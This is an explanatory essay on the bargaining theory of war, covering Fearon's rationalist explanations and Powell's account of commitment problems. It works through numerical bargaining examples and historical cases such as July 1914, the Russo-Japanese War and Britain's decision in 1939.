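# Fearon's Rationalist Explanations for War and Powell's Theory of Commitment Problems

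## Why costly war between rational states is a puzzle

The bargaining theory of war in political science treats war as a failed negotiation. States can settle a dispute by agreement or by fighting, and fighting kills people and destroys property on both sides. If both governments know this beforehand, they have a reason to skip the war and agree to roughly the outcome it would have produced. The theory tries to explain why states sometimes fight anyway.

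James Fearon gave the question its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked which explanations of war hold if the leaders of both states are rational and count the costs. Robert Powell returned to the question in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Powell thought that formal research had by then concentrated on what states don't know about each other, and that it explained long wars poorly and gave strange readings of some famous ones. He set out to show how states that know everything relevant can still go to war, and that several seemingly different paths to war share one mechanism. In their obituary of Powell, *In Memoriam*, Fearon, Lake and colleagues (2022) call the paper his most widely cited article.

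Older explanations mostly looked for a motive. The review essay *The Scourge of War* (2026) covers two recent examples by historians. Margaret MacMillan finds greed, self-defense, and emotions and ideas recurring over the centuries, while Richard Overy lists resources, security, belief and power. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe the traditional approach as one in which finding the motive was enough to explain the war. But motives are more common than wars. When researchers counted all the pairs of states that could have fought, not only those that did, they found that most pairs stayed at peace, including some with real conflicts of interest. A motive explains why two states want the same province, but not why they fight over it when they could divide it or buy it.

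Scholars who considered the costs of war usually separated "unwanted" wars, which leaders stumbled into, from "wanted" ones, which leaders judged worth fighting. Wanted wars seemed to need no further explanation because these scholars assumed that no settlement could have satisfied both sides. Fearon thinks these wars still need explaining. Suppose two states fight for a year and end with a border at the river. Both would have done better to agree on that border a year earlier, even if the winner gained far more than it lost in the fighting. Economists call such an outcome inefficient, meaning that some alternative would have left both parties better off. Unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake, war is always inefficient after the fact (*ex post*), so the puzzle is why they could not reach the same terms beforehand (*ex ante*).

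*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) compares costly war to a poker game in which an official burns part of every player's holdings after each round. The players would settle up and leave.

### The bargaining range

Fearon represents the issue in dispute between two states, A and B, as a line from 0 to 1. If the issue is a strip of territory, for example, x is the share that A controls. A wants x as close to 1 as possible, and B wants it close to 0. We assume for now that both states are risk-neutral, meaning they judge a gamble only by its average payoff. A settlement at x is then worth x to A and 1 − x to B.

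War is a costly lottery. A wins with probability p, the winner takes the whole strip, and the states pay costs of cA and cB whoever wins. A's expected value for war is therefore

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

and B's, by the same reasoning, is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers a settlement to war if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently, if x is less than p + cB. So any settlement between p − cA and p + cB is better than war for both states. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, or less if the range is cut off at 0 or 1, and it cannot be empty as long as fighting is costly for both states.

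Fearon illustrates the point with money. Two players have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30

to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30. But their two war values add up to only $60, and there is $100 on the table. The other $40 is what fighting would burn, and the players can share it if they keep the peace. In whole dollars, every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than war.

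Changing the odds of winning shifts the range of deals that both states prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between $60 and $100. A stronger state gets more, but its strength gives neither side a reason to fight. Lake and Wan draw the same lesson: power affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war. The range also doesn't determine which deal the states will strike. A state that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may take nearly all of the $40 between the two limits, and the other will still accept because the deal is slightly better than fighting.

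Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have large values of c even if a war would do them little damage. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so A's value for war is p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). With even odds and d = 0.4, each side again expects $30 out of $100, and the bargaining range is again $40 wide.

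### What the result assumes

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers especially strong.

One assumption is that the states know there is a single true probability that A would win. Their estimates of it may differ, and each state may be so confident of victory that neither sees a deal worth taking. But the two states' true chances of winning must add up to one, so if their estimates of their own chances add up to more, at least one estimate is wrong, and rational states know this. The bargaining range still exists even when disagreement hides it from them.

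Fearon assumes that the states are not risk-loving. Roughly, a leader prefers a certain half of what is at stake to a coin toss for all or nothing. The settlement x = p gives A for certain the share that war would give it on average. A risk-averse A prefers this settlement to war even before counting the costs of fighting, and so does a risk-averse B, whose share is 1 − p. Risk aversion therefore widens the range of settlements that both states prefer to war, and such a range would exist between two risk-averse states even if war had no costs. The assumption excludes leaders who, like compulsive gamblers, would repeatedly stake the state and the regime. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he names Hitler as a possible exception.

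The issue can be divided, so every point on the line is a possible settlement. Otherwise, the range might contain nothing the states could agree to. If the $100 were a single banknote that nobody could change, one player would get $100 and the other nothing, and neither amount is between $30 and $70.

Powell later showed that some agreement better than war exists even where Fearon's assumptions about risk and divisibility fail. Suppose two states love risk, so that a share x is worth only x² to them. In the $100 game, with the cost of war still at 0.2, war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each. A certain share would have to be about $55 to match that, and no split of $100 gives both states that much. But the states could toss a coin for the whole sum without fighting, which is worth 0.5 to each. A coin toss also works for the banknote. War is a costly lottery, and both states always do better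 with a lottery that has the same odds and no cost. However, the loser of the toss may refuse to pay, and Powell therefore treats both cases as commitment problems.

### Three explanations that miss the question

If there is always a deal that both states prefer to war, an explanation of war has to show why they did not reach it. Fearon finds that three of the most common explanations, as scholars usually state them, do not address this question.

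One common explanation for war is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could make and enforce law. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Man, the State, and War* (1959) made the argument famous, wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Fearon accepts that nothing stops states from using force, but asks why they would want to when a deal could spare both sides the losses of fighting. The security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, leaves the same question unanswered. Suppose state A arms out of fear, and state B becomes so alarmed that it attacks. If A foresaw the attack, the argument works only if no deal could have averted it, yet the bargaining range contains deals that both sides prefer to war. If A did not foresee it, the war came from a mistake, and we need to know why two governments able to talk to each other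 failed to correct it. In Fearon's own account, anarchy matters only in situations where the lack of an enforcer makes a particular bargain impossible.

The most common informal explanation is that states fight when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalized it in *The War Trap* (1981), in which war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. The weakness of this explanation is that it compares war with the status quo rather than with the settlements the two sides could reach. Suppose A holds $20 of the $100 and B holds $80. War is worth $30 to A, so A prefers fighting to the status quo. But B would keep only $30 on average if it fought, and could keep $69 by giving A $11. A's preference for war over the status quo explains why A makes a demand, but not why B refuses it or why the two fail to agree on one of the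 many divisions that both prefer to war. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, keep expected gain as a prerequisite for war, requiring that at least one side expect to gain from fighting, and add that bargaining must also break down.

Another common explanation for war is that a declining state attacks a rising rival now because the rival may attack later, when the declining state is weaker. Fearon asks why the rising state, which does not want a war while it is still weak, does not offer concessions, now and in the future, that make attacking it pointless. He also asks why the declining state should expect a later attack and not another bargain, since war will be just as wasteful then. A coming shift in power is not enough by itself to make war rational. Fearon thinks rational preventive wars are possible, but only because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep its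 promises of future concessions.

Fearon also examines two arguments that states go to war because they miscalculate, either about relative strength or about an opponent's willingness to fight. These arguments address the question, but they don't explain why the states could not correct the error by talking.

### Which wars count as "rationalist"

Costly war has other possible explanations. Leaders may be irrational, and neglect the costs or misjudge how their actions will produce them. Or they may be rational but enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon sets both possibilities aside by treating each state as a single actor that weighs all the costs and benefits. He admits in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject. In it, he also calls the mechanism of leaders who escape the costs very important in practice.

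The $100 game shows how much this leaves out. If a ruler on each side collects the winnings and the citizens pay the $20, war is worth $50 to each ruler. The only split both rulers would accept is then an even one, which is no better for them than fighting. If the victor also gains a little glory, no split is acceptable to both. Jackson and Morelli therefore use a broader definition, under which leaders act rationally if they maximize their own payoffs given their own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong and the payoffs differ from their countries'. They add two causes to Fearon's list: leaders whose incentives diverge from those of their populations, and disputes among many parties in which every possible agreement can be blocked by some coalition. They recognize the danger that, under such a broad definition, any act looks rational if we suppose that the actor got enough satisfaction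 from it.

Fearon defends the narrow version by arguing that nobody can say how much irrationality contributes to war without first knowing what rational states would do. For example, if secrecy about military strength were often a major influence on the odds of victory, rational leaders should lower their own estimate of winning when an adversary refuses to back down. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revised their view of an opponent's resolve. This suggests that limits on leaders' reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than military secrets do. The deliberately unrealistic assumption of rationality is useful for making this comparison, but the result is also evidence against treating the assumption as a description of real leaders. Thirty years later, Lake and Wan still name the rationality of decision makers as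 the theory's major challenge.

Another objection is that anarchy is always present and states always have secrets, yet war comes and goes, and a constant cannot explain something that varies. Fearon agrees, but replies that the mechanisms have to come first, because only a specific model shows which variables to look at. In his model of preventive war, for example, the outcome depends on how large the shift in power is compared with the cost of fighting, and both differ from case to case.

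Gartzke argues that if uncertainty makes states fight, some pairs of states facing the same uncertainty must remain at peace, since otherwise there would be nothing to be uncertain about. Fearon's conditions would then be necessary but not sufficient for war, and predicting which crisis will become a war would be little better than guessing. This argument limits forecasts of individual wars more than it limits claims about what makes war more likely. It also applies mainly to explanations based on uncertainty, which Gartzke considers the most important kind.

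Fearon is left with three possible reasons why rational states fail to reach a deal inside the bargaining range. They may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it, so neither can tell which deals the other would accept. They may face a commitment problem, where both would prefer some deal to war, but at least one would later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Or the issue may be indivisible, with so few ways to resolve it that none falls inside the range. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could logically lead to war but finds it less convincing as an explanation of actual wars.

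## Private information and indivisible issues

Historians often trace a war to a wrong guess about the other side. Fearon's examples include Germany, which misjudged whether Russia and Britain would fight in 1914, and North Korea, which misjudged whether the United States would defend the South. Such errors are possible because states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight. But ignorance alone can't explain a war, because governments could clear up a misunderstanding by talking.

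Disagreements about strength raise the same problem. Suppose both players in the $100 game are sure they would win. Each then values war at $80, after the $20 cost, and no split of $100 can give both of them $80. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. Two rational states can therefore disagree about the odds only if they know different things. Each should then distrust its own estimate, because it leaves out what the other knows, and both could gain by pooling their information. The theory has to explain why they don't share what they know, or why they don't believe each other.

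### The take-it-or-leave-it game

Fearon starts with two states, A and B, that cannot talk. A takes a share x of the disputed territory, and B either accepts the division or fights. Both know that A would win a war with probability p = 0.5, and that war would cost A 0.1. B knows its own cost of war, but A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5.

If B accepts, it keeps 1 − x. If it fights, it expects 0.5 − cB. So B fights if its cost is less than x − 0.5, and the chance of this is (x − 0.5)/0.5, or 2x − 1. A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war and gets x if B accepts, so its average payoff is

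(2x − 1) × 0.4 + (2 − 2x) × x = −2x² + 2.8x − 0.4

which is highest at x = 0.7.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.40 |

A could avoid all risk by demanding 0.5, but it does better on average by demanding 0.7 and accepting a 40 percent chance of war. If A knew B's cost, cB, it would demand 0.5 + cB, which B would be just willing to accept, and there would be no war. If cB were 0.1, for example, A would get 0.6 in peace instead of demanding 0.7 and getting a war worth 0.4.

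The risk of war also depends on A's own cost of fighting. If war costs A 0.3, its best demand falls to 0.6 and the chance of war to 0.2. If war costs A 0.5, A takes no risk. Fearon proves that, in a broad class of cases, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's cost is low enough.

The two states in this game agree about their relative strength, but uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting can still lead them to war. Fearon uses this to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about which is stronger.

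### Why B's announcements change nothing

B could try to tell A its cost before A makes a demand, but if that cost is high, B has a reason to keep quiet. When B's cost is 0.4, a demand of 0.7 leaves B with 0.3, but A would leave it only 0.1 if A knew B's cost.

Cheap talk is game theorists' term for statements that don't themselves affect either side's payoffs. Fearon shows that it changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war in this game. Suppose A would demand 0.6 after a tough speech and 0.7 after a mild one. If B is willing to accept 0.7, it would rather give up 0.6, so it makes the tough speech whatever its real cost of war. B would then make the mild speech only if it intended to fight over a demand of 0.7. A would therefore know that demanding 0.7 after a mild speech meant certain war, worth 0.4 to A, when it could have 0.5 in peace. So A would never make these different demands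 after the two speeches. Fearon's proof covers cases in which A does not pick its demand at random. He suspected that the result holds more widely but did not prove it.

The result also depends on the states having only one issue to settle. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, showed that statements alone can be informative when there are two issues, because a state can make its claim on one issue more believable by conceding the other. Trager's example is President Kennedy, who told Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961 that "we are not now talking about Laos" while trying to convince him that the United States would not yield over Berlin.

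In Trager's numerical example, B makes the threats and A decides what to concede. Peace on its own terms is worth 50 to B, and war is worth 20. Losing an issue lowers the value of peace by 35 if B considers the issue important and by 5 if it does not, so B will fight for an important issue but not for an unimportant one. If B says that only the first issue matters, A concedes that issue and keeps the other. If B says that both matter, A concedes both with probability 0.64 and otherwise concedes nothing. When B cares only about the first issue, telling the truth therefore gets it 45, while exaggerating gets it an average of 39.2 (50 with probability 0.64, and a war worth 20 otherwise). B still bluffs when neither issue matters, by saying that both do. Even so, when B says that both matter, A's estimate of the chance that B will fight unless it gets both rises from 36 to 69 percent. Most real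 negotiations cover several issues, so diplomats can probably learn more from each other's words than the one-issue game implies.

### Why costly signals can raise the risk of war

B can also send a costly signal, an action that conveys resolve because a state without resolve would not want to bear its burdens. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances and supporting troops abroad. Leaders can also make public commitments that would hurt them at home if they backed down, although the model does not cover this because it treats each state as a single actor.

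An action that might start a war is often a good signal of resolve. Suppose mobilizing carries a 20 percent risk of war and otherwise wins B a settlement worth 0.5. If B's cost of war is 0.05, war is worth 0.45 to it, and the risk lowers its average payoff by only 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If its cost is 0.45, war is worth 0.05 and the same risk lowers its payoff by 0.09. B is therefore more willing to mobilize when its cost of war is low, so A can learn something about B's resolve from seeing it mobilize. But the signal is informative only because it carries a real risk of war, and sometimes war will follow, so costly signals can give states more information about each other and still make war more likely.

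Fearon extends this logic to war. A state may fight over something minor so that others will not think it is easy to coerce. Some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation such as Finland may fight a losing war against a much larger one to show that it is hard to subdue. A rising state may seek a war because winning is the only convincing proof of its new strength.

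### July 1914 and the Russo-Japanese War

In July 1914, German leaders secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it would fight. Reports from London on 26 July that Britain might join France and Russia also had little effect. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg worried that Britain and France would support Russia because they thought German mobilization was a bluff and were bluffing in response.

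Bethmann also hid how strongly Germany supported Austria. If this became known, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he might lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and of the public in Britain. He therefore avoided asking the British directly what they would do, and pretended to go along with their proposal for a conference. Fearon suggests that this is why the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July, when Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down. The discounted warnings fit the cheap-talk result closely, but Bethmann's secrecy fits the model less well because part of his motive came from domestic politics.

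The 1904 war between Japan and Russia involved private information about military strength. Russian leaders and most European observers thought Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. During 1903 Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions, largely because its leaders believed Japan would not dare attack.

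Japan knew more than Russia did, because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in Northeast Asia and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. But Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops. Japan could have been more persuasive by explaining how it planned to win, but this would have made winning less likely.

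Secrecy may not fully explain Russia's low opinion of the Japanese military. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who found that many Russians had a "derisory" view of it, though Nish thought Japanese concealment might have contributed. A fully rational Russian government would also have asked what Japan knew that made it so persistent. Fearon found no crisis in which leaders clearly revised their estimate of an opponent's strength in this way.

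### Is the outbreak of war a matter of chance?

Gartzke bases the argument that uncertainty is not sufficient for war on how states choose their demands. A state's demand already reflects everything it knows about its opponent, so that knowledge can't explain why the opponent refuses, and what the state doesn't know can't have influenced the demand. Gartzke compares the state to an archer who corrects for everything that regularly affects the arrow's flight. If a shot still misses, the cause is something peculiar to that shot. In the take-it-or-leave-it game, A demands 0.7 regardless of B's actual cost, so there is war if that cost is 0.19 and peace if it is 0.21.

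Gartzke also makes a more precise claim, that crises meeting Fearon's conditions should end in war about half the time. He derives it from a version of the $100 game in which A's cost is $20 and B's is equally likely to be any amount between zero and some upper limit. In his solution, A makes a demand that an opponent with average costs would just accept, so half of all opponents fight. But this isn't A's best demand if A counts its own cost of fighting. If B's cost can be as high as $50, A demands $75 in Gartzke's solution and gets $52.50 on average. A demand of $65 would get it $54.50 on average, with only a 30 percent chance of war. The frequency of war therefore depends on the costs, and researchers can study how it changes as the costs change.

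The rest of Gartzke's argument still limits what we can learn from historical cases. If the same conditions sometimes end in war and sometimes in peace, the wars of 1914 and 1904 can show that incentives to bluff were present, but not how often such incentives lead to war. To estimate that, Gartzke says, researchers need a sample that includes crises that ended peacefully. He also expects war to be less frequent between states that can signal to each other more credibly.

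### Long wars and Britain's decision in 1939

Powell thinks that private information explains the start of many conflicts better than their length. Each side learns about the other by fighting, so a war that began because of private information should become easier to settle as it goes on. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell quotes Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. The objection applies to fewer wars between states. Of 78 such wars from 1816 to 1985, only 13 lasted three years or more, though these were among the most destructive.

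Powell also objects to an assumption in the standard models that few scholars had noticed. In these models, a state with complete information about a dissatisfied opponent always prefers satisfying it to fighting, however much it must concede. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.8 and war would destroy 40 percent of the prize. War is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to A, so B can satisfy A by conceding 0.48 and keep 0.52. B would expect only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 from fighting. The difference of 0.4 is the amount that war would destroy. War can then occur only if B offers too little because it doesn't know how much A requires.

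Britain's behavior before the Second World War only partly fits this account. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, British officials were very unsure how far Hitler meant to go. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, as if looking for the smallest ones that would keep the peace. But after Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to Prime Minister Chamberlain that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." The standard models don't explain this kind of war, in which Britain fought because it had learned what kind of opponent it faced.

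One reply is that the uncertainty was on the German side. Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler may have expected it to give way over Poland too, a possibility Powell considers in an appendix. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then canceled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He spent the following week trying to separate Britain and France from the Poles, and on the eve of the invasion he still expected them not to strike. Powell thinks it is impossible to tell from the evidence whether Hitler would have invaded that week had he been certain of British intervention, though the historian Gerhard Weinberg believes he would have. But Powell doubts that Hitler would have started the crisis that spring with such certainty, because he expected German strength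 to peak between 1943 and 1945 and preferred to avoid a direct confrontation with the West until Germany was ready.

Powell takes this to show that uncertainty affected when the war came, but not whether it would come. In May 1939 Hitler told his commanders that he doubted a peaceful settlement with England was possible in the long run. After France fell in June 1940, Britain again refused to negotiate, and Hitler ordered an air offensive and prepared an invasion. Powell argues that by then Hitler was attacking Britain because it stood firm, not because he doubted its resolve.

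The events of 1940 are weaker evidence than Powell suggests about what Hitler would have done earlier. With France defeated, Hitler considered Britain's military situation hopeless, so he must have expected much smaller losses from attacking it than from a war against both countries. Powell acknowledges that his conclusion is a judgment about something that did not happen, and that bargaining models with private information can accommodate almost any behavior, which makes it hard to rule out that explanation by logic alone. His argument is more convincing for Britain, where better information about Hitler made the government more willing to fight.

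### Issues that states cannot divide

If well-informed states can still fight, something other than secrecy must prevent a deal. The issue may be indivisible, but Fearon doubted that this is often the real cause of a war, because states have other ways to compromise. They can pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States can also link the dispute to another and trade concessions. Or they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

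The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Two kings cannot share a throne, but in principle they could alternate. Fearon notes that probably nobody proposed this, because it would have violated so many conventions that it was unworkable in domestic politics. Similarly, princes regularly bought, sold and partitioned land before nationalism made this politically difficult. Fearon thinks the obstacle in such cases is usually domestic politics, not the nature of the issue.

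If no payment or compromise is possible, the states can still use Powell's lottery, which awards the whole prize with the same odds as war. Suppose A would win a war with probability p = 0.7 and fighting would destroy a share d = 0.4 of the prize. War is worth 0.42 to A and 0.18 to B, while the lottery is worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. In general, the lottery is worth p to A and war is worth p(1 − d), so A prefers the lottery whenever fighting destroys anything, and so does B.

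If A wins the lottery, B gets nothing, but its army is as strong as before. War is still worth 0.18 to B, so B would rather fight than accept the result. In Powell's model, by contrast, a state that loses a war is eliminated and can't reopen the dispute. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterward. He counts indivisibility as a commitment problem because the states can't commit to accepting the lottery's result.

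Other scholars give indivisibility a larger role. Powell cites Ron Hassner, who holds that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that other territory can come to seem so as a dispute drags on. He also cites Monica Toft, who explains ethnic violence in terms of indivisible territory. Stacie Goddard, in *Uncommon Ground* (2006), argues that whether a territory such as Jerusalem or Kashmir appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims. They choose justifications to gain an advantage in negotiations, but those justifications may appeal to some groups and alienate others, and so lock the parties into their positions. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* is more optimistic about settling such conflicts, drawing on evolutionary and cognitive research on religion.

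Powell accepts that states may bargain harder over some kinds of territory than others. Scholars who treat such territory as indivisible can still explain why partition or payment fails, but they also need to explain why the two sides fight instead of drawing lots. Powell's answer is that nobody can make the loser accept the result. Another possible answer is that people find the draw itself intolerable. Powell's calculation assumes that states care about who gets the territory and what the fighting destroys, but not about how the owner came to have it. A government that could survive losing a holy city in battle might not survive staking it on a lottery. That government would then value the draw at less than p, and possibly less than war.

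## Commitment problems: Fearon's three cases and Powell's single condition

Powell's lottery fails because nobody can make the loser accept the result. A negotiated division of territory can fail for a similar reason if one state will later be able to demand more. Fearon describes three kinds of commitment problem. A declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger, a state may attack to gain the advantage of striking first, or a state may refuse to give up territory that would strengthen its rival. In all three, the states have complete information, so they agree on the odds of victory and understand each other's aims.

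### Preventive war

Suppose A and B divide a territory in every period, forever. Each time, A demands a share, and B either accepts or attacks. If B attacks, the winner of the war decides the division from then on. A wins with probability p1 if the war happens in the first period, and with a higher probability, p2, if it happens later.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, holding the whole territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

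From the second period on, A will demand the largest share that B would rather give up than fight over. Fearon shows that this is p2 + cB(1 − δ). B can foresee the demand. To prevent an attack in the first period, A can at most leave B the whole territory for that one period. B attacks anyway if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

For example, let A's chance of winning rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and let war cost B 2, a fifth of the territory's total value. B expects 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 from attacking now. If it waits, A will demand 0.8 from the second period on, so B gets at most 1 now and 0.2 in each later period, a total of 2.8. B therefore attacks. Both states would prefer an even split forever, worth 5 to each, to war, but nothing stops A from demanding 0.8 once it is stronger.

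B attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects A to attack later. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great bargaining power over an oil-dependent United States. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) finds Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine consistent with preventive logic. According to the article, a declining state may worry that a rival will start a war later, or that the rival will use its new strength for coercion.

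B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting a larger demand, A would gain no bargaining power from its growth, and B would have no reason to attack first.

In 1914, German leaders feared that Russian military power would keep growing. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and the Near East without attacking Germany, and Austrian and German leaders thought such a policy might destabilize Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a preventive attack. But its compliance would have been hard to monitor, and a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push further because Austria would have had to give way.

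Fearon doesn't think this fear produced the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The fear made them more willing to risk war if Russia refused. The historian A. J. P. Taylor put more weight on prevention, writing that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest."

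A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new power. In classical balance-of-power politics, other states expected a state that gained territory to let them gain some too, and sometimes it did. Fearon interprets this practice, known as compensation, as a way to reduce the incentive for preventive war. It works only if the sources of power can be transferred, so Russia could have ceded land but not its economic growth.

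### Powell's general condition

Powell starts from the most that a rising state can credibly offer. Let V be the value of the whole prize over all periods, 1/(1 − δ), and let MA and MB be the amounts that each state can secure by force. In period t, A must offer B at least MB(t), or B will fight. A can give B the whole prize for the current period, which is worth 1. But from the next period on A will not settle for less than MA(t + 1), because it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly offer is therefore

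1 + δ[V − MA(t + 1)]

and there is war if MB(t) is larger than this. Since 1 + δV equals V, we can rearrange the condition as

δMA(t + 1) − MA(t) > V − [MA(t) + MB(t)]

The left side is the one-period shift in what A can secure by force. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the whole prize minus what the two states could get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift is larger than the surplus.

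In the case of preventive war, A's chance of winning rises from p to p + Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. The surplus in each period is then d. For patient states, with δ close to 1, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose A's chance of winning a war now is p = 0.4, and war destroys a fraction d = 0.2 of what the two sides are dividing. If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period. If A's chance of winning will rise by Δ = 0.4, to 0.8, war will later be worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to A. B will then have to concede that much and keep only 0.36, so it fights now. If Δ = 0.2, B will have to concede only 0.48 and can keep 0.52, so it prefers to wait. B fights now if Δ is greater than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here.

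Patience makes war more likely in this model. With Δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.8, the first period counts for a fifth of B's average payoff. If A gives B everything in that period, waiting is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488 to B, slightly more than fighting. With δ = 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.424, and B attacks. A will be able to give B much more later, but cannot commit to doing so. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, describes this problem as a kind of liquidity constraint and suggests that access to capital markets or foreign aid could ease it by increasing what A can credibly give.

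Fearon's threshold for war is lower because the rising state makes every demand in his model and so keeps the whole surplus from avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the surplus. If A made the demands in the example with Δ = 0.2, B would get only what it could win by fighting after the shift, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so it would rather fight before the shift for 0.48. When the rising state has all the bargaining power, any lasting rise in its strength can lead to war if the states are patient enough. A shift that meets Powell's condition leads to war even if the declining state keeps the whole surplus.

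### First strikes

Fearon uses two gunslingers to introduce the problem of striking first. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate.

Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and ps its chance if B does. A will keep to a division x only if x is at least pf − cA, and B only if x is at most ps + cB. No stable deal exists if

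pf − ps > cA + cB

In the $100 game, suppose the side attacking first wins with probability 0.6. A surprise attack is then worth $40 to either player, so only splits that give each player between $40 and $60 are stable. If the attacker wins with probability 0.75, a surprise attack is worth $55, and no split gives both players that much. An even split would still be better for both than attacking at the same time, which is worth $30 to each.

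Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another shift in power. A state that bargains instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, so its chance of winning falls from an attacker's to a defender's. If striking first adds f to a state's chance of winning and being attacked subtracts f, the shift is 2f. For patient states, the condition for war is 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the condition for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ.

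Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate every stable deal. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but he finds no evidence that they thought one side would want to attack no matter how they settled their disputes. They had lived in peace with the same military technology before July. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of stable deals and make other problems worse. In 1914, for example, it took relatively few costly signals to commit both sides to war.

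An offensive advantage can also mean that attacking takes fewer lives and resources than defending, without improving the attacker's odds. The range of stable deals then narrows, but there is no commitment problem. An offensive advantage can also mean that military technology makes total victory and total defeat more likely, which may make war less attractive to states that care mainly about survival.

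### Strategic territory

States often bargain over things that are sources of power. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggests that Stalin could not credibly promise not to press for more, and that this may have contributed to a war both sides wanted to avoid.

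Fearon found that bargaining over concessions that weaken a state leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer of territory causes a jump in military power. If each additional kilometer changes the odds only slightly, state A can take the territory in small slices, each chosen so that state B is just as well off accepting as fighting. B then never has a reason to resist. A mountain pass or a river can make this impossible, because A's chance of winning jumps as soon as it controls the crossing.

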